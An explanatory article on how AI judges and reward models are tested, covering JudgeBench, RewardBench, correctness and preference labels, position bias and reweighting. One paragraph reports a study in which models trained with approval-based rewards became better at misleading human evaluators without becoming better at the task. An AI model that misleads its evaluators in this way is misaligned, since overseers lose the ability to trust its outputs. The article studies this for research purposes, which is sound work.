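# Whether AI judges tested on checkable tasks can be trusted on open-ended work

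## What an AI judge is and how its accuracy is tested

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the outputs of other language models. A developer gives it a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and it returns a score or names the better answer, often with a written explanation. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attribute its appeal to the weaknesses of two older methods. Human experts grade carefully but are slow and expensive, while formulas that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer run instantly but miss most of what makes a story or an explanation good.

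Judges make mistakes, so researchers test them. The most objective tests compare a judge's verdicts with answers that are demonstrably right. These are easiest to find in mathematics, programming and exam questions, where a program can check the result. Developers also use judges on essays, advice, research reports and medical questions, which a program can't check. It is an open question whether a good score on checkable tasks is a reason to trust a judge on open-ended ones.

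### What a judge receives and returns

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, describe a judge as a function with up to four inputs: the item to grade, the criteria, the mode of grading and, in some cases, a reference answer. In pointwise grading, the judge sees one answer and scores it, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers and picks the better one, though sometimes it can also call a tie. In listwise grading, it ranks a whole set. The modes do not always give consistent results. For example, a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, but prefer B when it sees them side by side.

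An AI judge can be much more accurate when it has a reference answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. When the researchers had it solve each question separately first and included its solution in the grading prompt as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20. Some of the questions were elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve on its own, but the wrong answers it was grading had misled it. Essays and advice have no single correct answer to use as a reference.

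What developers often supply for such work is a rubric, a list of criteria by which the judge grades an output. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, set out the usual arithmetic. For each criterion $c_k$ the judge returns a verdict $z_k$, true or false, on whether the answer $o$ to the question $x$ meets it. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, and the score is

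$$r(x,o)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}[z_k=\text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, and the denominator is the sum of all the positive weights. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault. For example, an invented rubric for a question about a child's fever could have three criteria: explains when to call a doctor (weight 5), gives a safe dose (3), and recommends antibiotics without a diagnosis (−4). An answer that meets the first and third criteria but omits the dose scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

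### Reward models and automatic verifiers

A reward model does a similar job by different means. It is usually a language model that its developers have adapted to output a single number for an answer, with no text. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard training method. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and adjust the model until its scores $r$ predict the choices through the formula

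$$p(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Researchers test reward models the same way as judges, by checking whether the better answer gets the higher score. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) call the AI judge a form of reward model that writes text, and they see the two fields converging.

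An automatic verifier is a program that decides correctness without any judge. It may run unit tests on a piece of code or match a final answer against an answer key. If such a program can mark a task's outputs right or wrong, the task is checkable. An open-ended task has many acceptable outputs and no such program. (Some papers also use "verifier" for a reward model that classifies solutions as right or wrong, which blurs the difference between a fixed rule and a learned estimate.)

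Developers use judges and reward models mainly to evaluate models, select outputs and train models. In evaluation, the judge or reward model scores many models' answers to the same questions. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N answers and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. In training, the score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs with high rewards. The lack of a verifier affects training most directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers has greatly improved models on reasoning tasks but does not easily extend to work whose quality nobody can check directly. For that work, a reward model or a judge supplies the reward. Zhang and colleagues list medical consultation and scientific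 question answering among the current examples.

### Ten pairs of answers

To validate a judge is to measure how often its verdicts match labels that the tester trusts. Suppose a tester has ten questions, each with one correct answer and one incorrect answer, and asks a judge to pick the correct one. The results might look like this:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
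| Label | A | B | A | A | B | B | A | B | B | A |
| Judge's pick | A | B | A | B | B | B | A | B | A | A |

The judge is wrong on pairs 4 and 9, so its accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. But a judge that tossed a coin would get about half the pairs right, and accuracy alone does not show how far above that level a judge stands. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the labels and the judge each pick A and B. Both have five As and five Bs, so $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) gives the conventional bands, in which values from 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", and 0.6 upwards "substantial".

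The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If the correct answer came first in eight of the ten pairs, a judge that always output "A" would also reach 80% accuracy. Chance agreement would then be 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the judge's kappa would be zero.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which ran 21 judges on three well-known tests, shows how far raw agreement and kappa can differ with real judges. On MT-Bench, the test that Zheng and colleagues built, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, although it agreed with people on 85% of pairs. Raw agreement and kappa are comparable only when they cover the same items, and here the 85% leaves out every pair that people called a tie, whereas the kappa seems to include them. This makes the gap somewhat larger than it should be. With two equally common options and no ties,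 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The level of agreement expected by chance also varies between tests. It is 50% when a judge picks one of two answers, and 25% in RewardBench 2, where Malik and colleagues ask for the one correct answer among four.

The results in the table can also mislead because many judges favour an answer for its place in the prompt, which researchers call position bias. Suppose the judge above picked whichever answer came first on pairs 1, 3 and 7. The correct answer came first in all three, so its verdicts counted as correct. If the answers were swapped, it would get all three wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore run every pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as errors, which would cut this judge's accuracy from 80% to 50%. Zheng and colleagues had used a milder rule that counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

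In an early test of position bias, Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. In 2026, position bias still varies widely between models. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins departs from one half, and found a gap of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts each time they repeated the test, so a tester who looked only at repeatability would have rated it highly.

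### Preference labels and correctness labels

The labels used to test an AI judge come in two main kinds. A preference label records which output a person liked better. A correctness label records which output is objectively right, and it usually comes from an automatic verifier.

MT-Bench, the best-known early test, used preference labels. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from travel writing to coding, and collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time. They agreed with one another 81% of the time, which limits how much agreement anyone can expect from a judge. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong judge could replace human raters, which was reasonable for measuring what people prefer.

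Human preference is a weaker basis for measuring what is true. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that refusals to answer lowered people's overall scores most, while factual errors and inconsistencies carried much less weight, so a single preference score can hide them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested directly how well people spot errors. They gave people three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, with a bonus for being right. The evaluators misjudged between 31% and 43% of the outputs. After the researchers trained the models with rewards that imitate human approval, evaluators misjudged between 46% and 59%, although the models had barely improved at the tasks. The time limits account for some of this. The correct answers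 in the reading task came from small groups of people who had no time limit, so the experiment is evidence against the judgement of hurried raters, who usually supply preference labels, more than against human judgement in general.

A judge that agrees with human labels may be repeating the labelers' mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that on some questions people have no settled view and answer only because someone asked, so high agreement with those answers doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

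In 2024, Tan and colleagues proposed comparing two answers first on whether they follow the instruction, then on whether they are correct, and only then on style. If a model is asked for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is true but ignores the question. A correct answer beats both, even if it is plainly written. Their test, JudgeBench, consists of pairs of answers in which a verifier has marked one right and the other wrong. Malik and colleagues also chose correctness over preference for most of RewardBench 2, arguing that preferences are subjective.

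The two kinds of label are not always easy to separate. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, two language models judged which answers were accurate, and the builders kept only the labels on which both agreed. People can also supply labels that have little to do with taste. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), human annotators judged whether the output met a stated criterion in each of 2,458 cases from long research answers and the logs of coding agents. So correctness labels of a sort are possible without a verifier, but they take far more human time than running a script to check answers against a key.

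### The argument in three claims

That difference in cost is the root of the argument that tests of judges are a biased sample. Statisticians speak of selection bias when the cases someone has measured differ systematically from the cases they want to know about. Applied to judges, the argument combines three claims:

1. Tests with correctness labels cluster in checkable tasks.
2. Judges are least needed in checkable tasks, because an automatic verifier can do the work.
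3. A judge's accuracy on checkable tasks may not transfer to open-ended ones.

Each of these claims can be true or false without the others, though people tend to assert them together. If a judge's accuracy came from one general ability to notice errors, its results on a mathematics test would be a good predictor of how well it grades essays, and the first two claims could both be true without causing a problem. Accuracy might also fail to transfer but cause little trouble, if there were enough sound tests on open-ended work that nobody had to extrapolate from other tasks.

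The first claim can be checked by tallying the tasks in existing tests and the sources of their labels. Checking the second requires evidence about where developers use judges and whether they had a verifier available. The second claim is probably too strong, because even a checkable task can leave some work for a judge. When Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from questions with known answers, their automatic checks marked some correct answers wrong over minor formatting issues. They added a language model as a second check and dropped the answers on which the two disagreed.

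The third claim matters most and is the hardest to settle. The best evidence would be the same judges' results on both kinds of task, with trustworthy labels for each, but open-ended tasks lack such labels. Experiments that vary one feature of a task at a time can help, as can expert re-grading and records of what happens when developers select or train with a judge's scores. "May not transfer" could also mean that judges do either worse or better on open-ended tasks. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which the wrong answer is hard to spot, and a judge that does badly on those could do better on two essays of plainly different quality.

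## Which tasks the correctness-labelled tests cover, and where judges are used

The argument's first two claims are factual and concern what the tests with correctness labels contain and what developers use judges for. This section starts with JudgeBench because it describes every step from exam question to test item, and several other tests are built in much the same way.

### From answer key to test pair

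Tan and colleagues took their questions from three existing collections. The knowledge questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 college-level exam questions in 14 subjects, each with up to ten options. The logic puzzles and competition mathematics came from LiveBench, and the programming contest problems came from LiveCodeBench. All three collections come with correct answers and a program that checks a model's output against them.

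GPT-4o, a strong general model of 2024, then answered each question several times. Suppose it attempted a chemistry question five times, picking the correct option C three times and option F twice. The checker would mark each attempt, and the builders would pair a C answer with an F answer. They discarded questions that GPT-4o got right every time or wrong every time, since these offered no such pair. They also dropped answers that the checker had marked wrong only for their format, because a judge could have picked these out by their layout.

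JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. (An appendix gives 46 for mathematics, but only 56 fits the total.) For the knowledge pairs, it drew 100 questions from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to only 347 of these 1,400 questions, and JudgeBench kept 11 from each subject. It covers law, for example, with only 11 pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions, which are very different from drafting a contract or advising a client.

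A question enters the test only if a program can check the answer, GPT-4o sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong, and exactly one answer in the pair is correct. The first condition excludes all open-ended work, which is the bias central to the argument.

JudgeBench keeps only questions on which GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers. This removes the questions that GPT-4o always gets right, so a judge will probably score lower on JudgeBench than on ordinary exam questions. It also ties the difficulty to one model. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the test with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% on GPT-4o's pairs to 45% on its own. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, from 57% on its own pairs to 54% on Claude's. A JudgeBench score therefore measures how well a judge handles questions that GPT-4o gets right only some of the time, not its accuracy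 on mathematics or code in general.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) filtered prompts in the same way in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They collected 32 answers to each prompt and usually dropped the prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% were correct. They wanted to exclude easy prompts and prompts where a model had guessed the right option with nonsensical reasoning.

Because of the third condition, that exactly one answer is correct, JudgeBench has no pairs in which both answers are good or both have the same weakness. Such pairs are common in open-ended work. Two cover letters may both be good, for example, and a judge then has to decide how much each merit and fault counts. JudgeBench's pairs are also unusually well matched, because both answers come from the same model. The right and wrong answers average 562 and 561 tokens (the word fragments that language models process),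 so a judge can't gain or lose by favouring length. Developers, by contrast, often compare different models, whose answers differ in length and polish.

A wrong answer can still mislead current judges when it is more elaborate than the right one. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, includes items of this kind. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found that GPT-5.6 lost 11 points of accuracy on them when it answered without reasoning first. Of 14 small "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text, 13 lost between 15 and 33 points.

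JudgeBench selects responses whose errors are hard to spot, which lowers judges' scores, but it also removes a distraction that judges face in ordinary use, which raises them. The net effect on a comparison with open-ended work can't be determined from the design.

JudgeBench is no longer difficult for the best judges. The best judge that Tan and colleagues tested, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 81%. In November 2026, Subramanian reported 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning, and 84.4% for GPT-5.6 without it. Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because Subramanian averages a judge's results over the two orders of presentation, whereas Tan and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as errors. The pairs have also been public since 2024, so newer models' training data may include them. Even so, the leading judges now get only about one pair in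 twenty wrong. The top two are 1.6 points apart, or about six pairs out of 350, so their JudgeBench scores are now little help to a developer choosing between them, for any kind of task.

### What the tests contain

JudgeBench is small, but its size seems to matter little. Enlarging its knowledge part from 154 pairs to 770 did not change the ranking of the six judges tested. For the first claim, it matters more whether other tests cover a wider range of tasks.

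Half of Frick and colleagues' test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), consists of human preference votes. The other half has correctness labels, and its 2,555 prompts come in roughly equal parts from five benchmarks with automatic verifiers: MMLU-Pro, MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (following explicit instructions that a program can check).

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger set built only from programming contests. The judge has to pick the working program in 2,103 pairs, the working repair of a faulty program in 2,409, and the correct test case (an input and the output a right solution should give) in 840. All the labels come from unit tests or known outputs.

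Tests for reward models cover a wider mix of tasks. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) combines 1,431 pairs on mathematics and code with 740 on safety and 814 on general chat. RM-Bench has a similar breakdown, according to *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before they score. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is the furthest from exam questions, and about 70% of its prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.

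Judges also grade short factual answers against a list of accepted ones. To test this grading, Feng, Zhang and Chen (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026) had people look up the facts for 400 answers because the existing answer lists were unreliable.

The table counts an item as checkable if a program could mark the answers, given a key or a set of tests.

| Test set | Source | Size | Tasks | Checkable share |
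|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues | 350 pairs | Exam questions, logic puzzles, mathematics, code | 100% |
| PPE, correctness half | Frick and colleagues | 2,555 prompts | Exam questions, science, mathematics, code, explicit instructions | 100% (about 80% without instructions) |
| CodeJudgeBench | Jiang and colleagues | 5,352 pairs | Writing code, repairing code, writing test cases | 100% |
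| Short factual answers | Feng and colleagues | 400 answers | Factual questions | 100% (people supplied the labels) |
| RM-Bench | *RM-R1* | 1,327 items | 529 mathematics, 228 code, 441 safety, 129 chat | 57% |
| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues | 2,985 pairs | 447 mathematics, 984 code, 740 safety, 814 chat | 48% |
| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | 1,865 prompts | 183 mathematics, 160 precise instructions, 475 factuality, 450 safety, 495 focus, 102 ties | 18% (44% with factuality) |

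About three quarters of the items in these seven sets are checkable, and averaging the seven percentages gives nearly the same figure. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the list of sets is incomplete, the sets use different units, and CodeJudgeBench alone supplies over a third of the items. Without CodeJudgeBench, the pooled share falls to about 62%. The first claim is right about the general tendency, but RewardBench 2 is a large exception.

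A task's share of the items can also differ from its share of the overall score. In RewardBench, mathematics and code make up 48% of the pairs but carry 22% of the weight in the original overall score, because Lambert and colleagues average over sections. In RewardBench 2, mathematics and precise-instruction items make up 18% of the prompts but a third of the score, because they are two of six equally weighted domains. The overall score on either test therefore depends on the mix of tasks and weights its builders chose.

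Safety items are the clearest case of labels that follow from a policy about what a model should do, rather than from an answer key or taste. In RewardBench, for instance, the better answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, and the better answer to a harmless request that contains an alarming word is a helpful reply. People can disagree with the policy. Malik and colleagues were aware of this and tried to stay conservative where users might differ.

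Instruction following is a partial exception. A program can confirm that an answer avoids the letter "u", but not that the answer is good. Malik and colleagues therefore checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not spoiled the chosen answer. These 160 prompts are the only ones they labelled with programs. For mathematics, they took the majority answer from several attempts and verified every item themselves, because extracting answers automatically was too unreliable.

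The "focus" domain, the largest in RewardBench 2, comes closest to open-ended work. It includes writing requests and general questions. To get an objective label, the builders had a language model alter the user's request slightly, then used answers to the altered version as the rejected answers. If the user asked for a poem about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work, for example, a rejected answer might be a decent poem about the keeper's first night. LLMBar, an earlier test that supplies 419 of RewardBench's 814 chat pairs, uses similar methods.

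This is a sensible way to test whether a judge reads the request carefully. But the judge only has to notice that one poem is on the wrong subject, not decide which of two poems on the right subject is better. Its task has one right answer even though the request is open-ended. If we count test items by the kind of judgement they require instead of the kind of prompt, the first claim fits RewardBench 2 better than the 18% in the table suggests.

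Tests that cover a broader range of tasks tend to use preference labels. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes RMB, a test for reward models that covers 49 real-world scenarios. It also lists the much narrower AceMath-RewardBench, which contains only mathematics. Malik and colleagues class RMB's scores as agreement with people or with another judge, unlike the accuracy scores of JudgeBench-style tests. A developer who wants to validate a judge on essays or advice can therefore find test items, but will usually have to accept someone's preferences as the standard.

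### Where developers use judges

The ideal evidence for the second claim would be a log of judge calls across the industry, sorted by task and marked to show whether a verifier was available. None of the studies discussed here has one. Norman and colleagues refer to hundreds of documented deployments in which companies use judges to evaluate working systems. This shows that the practice is common, but not what the judges grade.

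*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts eight published benchmarks by how much discretion the grader needs. It classes GPQA, LiveCodeBench and two mathematics sets as "answer-verifiable", and Arena-Hard, WildBench, WritingBench and IFEval as "judgment-intensive". Arena-Hard has 500 challenging prompts, and WildBench consists of real user queries, of which the study used 256. On both, the judge weighs qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. WritingBench covers many kinds of writing, and the study used its 555 English examples. Frick and colleagues count IFEval as verifiable because they use a program to check its explicit constraints, while Kim, Kim and colleagues ask a judge to score the response.

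Kim and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen different number scales, such as 0 to 5 or 0 to 100, and converted the scores to a common range. Changing the scale moved a score by more than 10 points out of 100 in 20% of cases on the judgement-intensive benchmarks and in 12% on the others. This suggests that a judge's scores are less stable where it has more discretion, but there were exceptions. Arena-Hard, a judgement-intensive benchmark, had a rate of 10%, while one of the mathematics sets had 15%. The experiment doesn't measure accuracy, because a stable score can still be wrong.

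Professional work provides stronger examples of judges being used where an answer key would not suffice. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges score 23 models' answers to 74 magistrate-level legal questions, giving each answer a score from 0 to 10. If every judge marks every answer once, they produce 6,808 grades. *PLawBench* (2026) covers legal analysis, drafting and consultation, and a single judge grades the responses against rubrics. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, and its two judges each assessed 21,600 responses. For comparison, JudgeBench requires 700 verdicts from each judge.

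Selection bias matters most if developers infer a judge's quality on open-ended work from its score on checkable tasks, and two of these projects did not rely on that inference. Before choosing a judge, PLawBench had people grade at least a tenth of the questions in each legal domain and compared three candidates with those grades. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview came closest and became the judge, although it was also one of the models under evaluation and so graded its own answers. For SciIntBench, three people independently labelled 1,000 of the responses. A developer with the money and patience to do this has much less need of JudgeBench. Although how closely judges match qualified people is a separate question, these checks weaken any general claim that people trust judges on open-ended work only because of their scores on mathematics and code.

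Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a reward model trained on people's choices. Lambert and colleagues trace the method's popularity to the difficulty of writing down an explicit reward for what people want. Developers therefore first adopted reward models for work on which they had no formula for success. Malik and colleagues also mention using them for data filtering, which can involve tasks of any kind.

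The questions people ask chatbots are further, indirect evidence of where judges are used. The preference half of PPE contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Frick and colleagues sampled the votes to balance the models, not the topics, so the sample should roughly preserve the visitors' mix of topics. They tagged 2,564 prompts (16%) as mathematics and 4,583 (29%) as instruction following, and a prompt could have several tags. In PPE's correctness half, mathematics, science, exam questions and code make up about 80% of the prompts.

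The contrast is only suggestive. Visitors to Chatbot Arena in 2024 were interested in comparing models, so they don't represent chatbot users as a whole. The tags don't separate checkable prompts from open-ended ones, and some of the untagged prompts surely concern code or facts. Most importantly, the figures count user requests, not judge calls. A developer may run a judge on the same few hundred mathematics problems every day during training and never use one on the requests most common in ordinary conversations.

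### Why checkable tasks still need judges

The second claim assumes that automatic verifiers do their work well. Often they don't, even when every question has a definite answer.

A typical verifier extracts a model's final answer, perhaps by looking for the words after "The answer is", and compares it with the key. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this fails. A model may phrase its conclusion unexpectedly, so that the program extracts the wrong text, or it may write a correct formula in a different form from the key. Specialised software can recognise many equivalent formulas, but an unsimplified equivalent is wrong if the question asks for the simplest form. Each new kind of question needs new matching rules, and many developers instead use a language model to compare the answer with the key.

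To test how well models do this, Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million answers to questions in mathematics, science, general reasoning and factual knowledge. They removed the cases on which three small models agreed, then had a larger model assess the rest with several prompts and set aside those on which its verdicts matched. People labelled the answers still in dispute, and most of the test items came from these. On this difficult remainder, the general models tested were between 57% and 81% accurate. The largest version of CompassVerifier, a model the researchers trained for this task, reached 91%.

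These figures show that marking answers against a key can require judgement. They don't show that general models misread one answer in five in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately removed the easy cases. About 60% of the test answers were wrong or invalid, so a rule that rejected everything would have been about as accurate as the weakest general models. The trained verifier did worst in mathematics, often treated as the standard example of a checkable subject, scoring 84% against 95% for factual knowledge.

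Liu and colleagues designed their test for the awkward cases in checkable work, but they excluded proofs, open-ended problems and numerical questions without a clear margin of error, because people could not label them simply as right or wrong. The test therefore left out the cases nearest to open-ended work.

Correctness labels based on an answer key can be wrong. Feng and colleagues studied short factual questions, for which a dataset usually lists a few acceptable answers. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 answers that people judged correct (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Looser matching, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, cut wrongful rejections to 19 but accepted 2 wrong answers.

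A judge with the same reference list did better. Of 624 answers, reference-based judging wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the list was incomplete. On 26 factually correct answers that the dataset marked wrong, judges that saw only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that also received relevant facts from an independent search gave between 0.65 and 0.78.

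Correctness labels on short factual questions are better founded than preferences, but they can still be wrong or disputed. Feng and colleagues estimate that, in the larger dataset they sampled, about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were correct, while 4% of those marked correct were incorrect. A judge validated against the original labels would lose marks for recognising correct answers that the list had missed. The people who relabelled the answers also disagreed on 44 of the 400 cases, which a third annotator settled.

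Sometimes the verifier works but is inconvenient to run. Jiang and colleagues note that executing code requires a suitable environment for each program, which becomes a burden when a system generates many candidate solutions. A judge that reads the code doesn't need these environments. Technical work can also involve questions that a test suite doesn't settle. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns software for engineering simulations, uses three judges to classify each case independently, and GPT-6 Astra decides when they disagree on any label.

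A more basic limit on verifiers is that they need an answer key or a set of tests, and new problems don't come with one. The contest problems in CodeJudgeBench have unit tests because the organisers wrote them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a new program usually has no tests, and someone who asks it to solve a new equation doesn't have the solution. If a developer wants to generate sixteen attempts and show the user the best, a judge may be the only practical way to choose.

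JudgeBench is directly relevant to that situation because its judges compare two answers to a hard question without an answer key. The second claim is therefore too strong. There are more ways to grade mathematics and code without a judge than there are for essays, but judges are still used for many maths and coding tasks, so it is worth testing how well they do on them.

The lack of an answer key is also the main reason JudgeBench is difficult, because judges have to work out the right answer themselves. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer per question and asked the 14 small decision models whether each response agreed with it. Their accuracy ranged from 67% to 85% without the reference, but eleven of the 14 scored between 90% and 93% with it, about as well as the best reasoning judges.

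## Statistical reasons why accuracy may not carry over

Most judges work on several types of task. A judge's accuracy in use is the average of its accuracy on each type, weighted by how often that type occurs:

$$A_{\text{use}}=\sum_k w_k\,a_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of the judge's verdicts that concern task type $k$, and $a_k$ is the share of those verdicts that are right. Tests with correctness labels measure $a_k$ for mathematics, code and exam questions, but not for essays or advice.

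Suppose 20% of a judge's verdicts are on checkable tasks, where its accuracy is 95%, and the other 80% are on open-ended tasks, where nobody has measured its accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × $a$, where $a$ is its accuracy on open-ended tasks. This could be anywhere from 19%, if $a$ is 0, to 99%, if $a$ is 1. If the judge compares pairs of answers and does at least as well as a coin toss, $a$ is at least 0.5 and its overall accuracy is between 59% and 99%.

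A bigger test on mathematics and code would barely change these limits. Ten thousand more checkable pairs would make the 95% more precise, but the full range would still be 80 points wide because nobody has tested 80% of the verdicts. Checking a small sample of open-ended verdicts would help far more. If experts checked 100 of them at random and found 70 right, $a$ would be about 70%, with a margin of error of 9 points, and overall accuracy would be about 75%, give or take 7 points.

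The assumption that a judge does at least as well as chance can also fail. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study of judges that checked feedback on 366 faulty high-school programs, found that they had a strong tendency to approve, recognising over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. A coin toss would have caught half of the invalid feedback. At exactly 96% and 25%, a judge would be right 89% of the time if nine tenths of the feedback were valid, but only 39% of the time if one fifth were. Accuracy therefore depends on the mix of good and bad outputs even within a single type of task.

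### What reweighting can repair

A judge's accuracy in use can differ from its test score for three reasons. The mix of tasks may be different, the judge may be more or less skilled at the tasks it is used for, or the people relying on it may mean something else by "better" than the test labels do. Statisticians can correct for a difference in the mix by reweighting the test results.

A judge's overall accuracy depends on the mix of tasks if it judges some kinds better than others. For example, a judge that is right on 95% of mathematics and 70% of essays will score 90% on a test that is 80% mathematics and 20% essays. If a developer then uses it on 20% mathematics and 80% essays, and its accuracy on each kind stays the same, it will be right 75% of the time. The developer can calculate this from the test results by giving each essay verdict a weight of 4 (0.8/0.2) and each mathematics verdict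 a weight of 0.25 (0.2/0.8).

Reweighting only works if the test contains some essays. If it has none, the weight for essays is 0.8 divided by zero, and there are no essay verdicts to apply it to. JudgeBench contains no open-ended work, so reweighting its results can't show how accurate a judge is on such work.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state the conditions formally. Let $P_s$ be the distribution of cases in the source domain, where labels exist, and $P_t$ the distribution in the target domain, where the developer wants to use the judge. Each case has an input $x$ (the prompt, the answer and any reference) and a label $y$. Reweighting by $P_t(x)/P_s(x)$ gives the right result if every kind of input in the target domain also occurs in the source domain, and the same input has the same chance of being labelled correct in both. In practice, a developer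 also has to estimate the weights, which can introduce further errors.

They also prove that no method can guarantee a repair from unlabelled target data without some assumption about the missing labels. For example, if a judge gives every essay in a set the same score, a developer without labels can't tell whether three quarters of the essays are good or only one quarter. Any single probability the developer assigns to an essay being good will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of those cases.

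A judge's stated confidence is often too high or too low, and a developer can correct it with a formula fitted on labelled cases. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a formula fitted in one domain still worked in another, using 13 judges, eight domains and 1,176 transfers. This is a narrower question than whether a judge's verdicts are right. The difference between the domains in the share of graded answers that were correct was a weak predictor of failure. Its correlation with failure was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Sixteen labels from the target domain were more useful. Corrections fitted on them did harm at a rate of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a common type of correction fitted on the source domain.

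None of this tests open-ended work directly, because the labels in all eight domains came from fixed rules or rough proxies. A summary's label, for instance, depended mainly on how many words it shared with a reference summary. But the results show that a judge's confidence can fail to carry over even between tasks that a program can mark.

Reweighting can also miss a change in the judge's skill when the tasks look the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a way to calibrate judges against trusted labels, distinguishes a change in prompts from "transport failure". The prompts can be identical while a new model answers them in a different style, which interacts with the judge's biases. Suppose a developer validates a judge on short answers and then trains the model to write long ones. A judge that favours length will now overrate many of them, but comparing only the prompts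 would not reveal the problem. The paper proposes checking whether the calibrated scores still match trusted labels on average for each new model, which again requires labels.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s. They usually describe a diagnostic test by two rates, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to AI judges. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. (In medicine, these are the shares of ill people who test positive and of healthy people who test negative.)

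The two rates can change with the group of people tested. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a study could misrepresent a test's performance in practice if it included too narrow a range of patients, a problem researchers came to call "spectrum bias". *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how it arises. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L, and every measurement has some error. Someone whose true level is 7.1 may easily test negative, while someone at 12 almost never will. A test's error rate therefore depends on how many of the people tested are close to the threshold.

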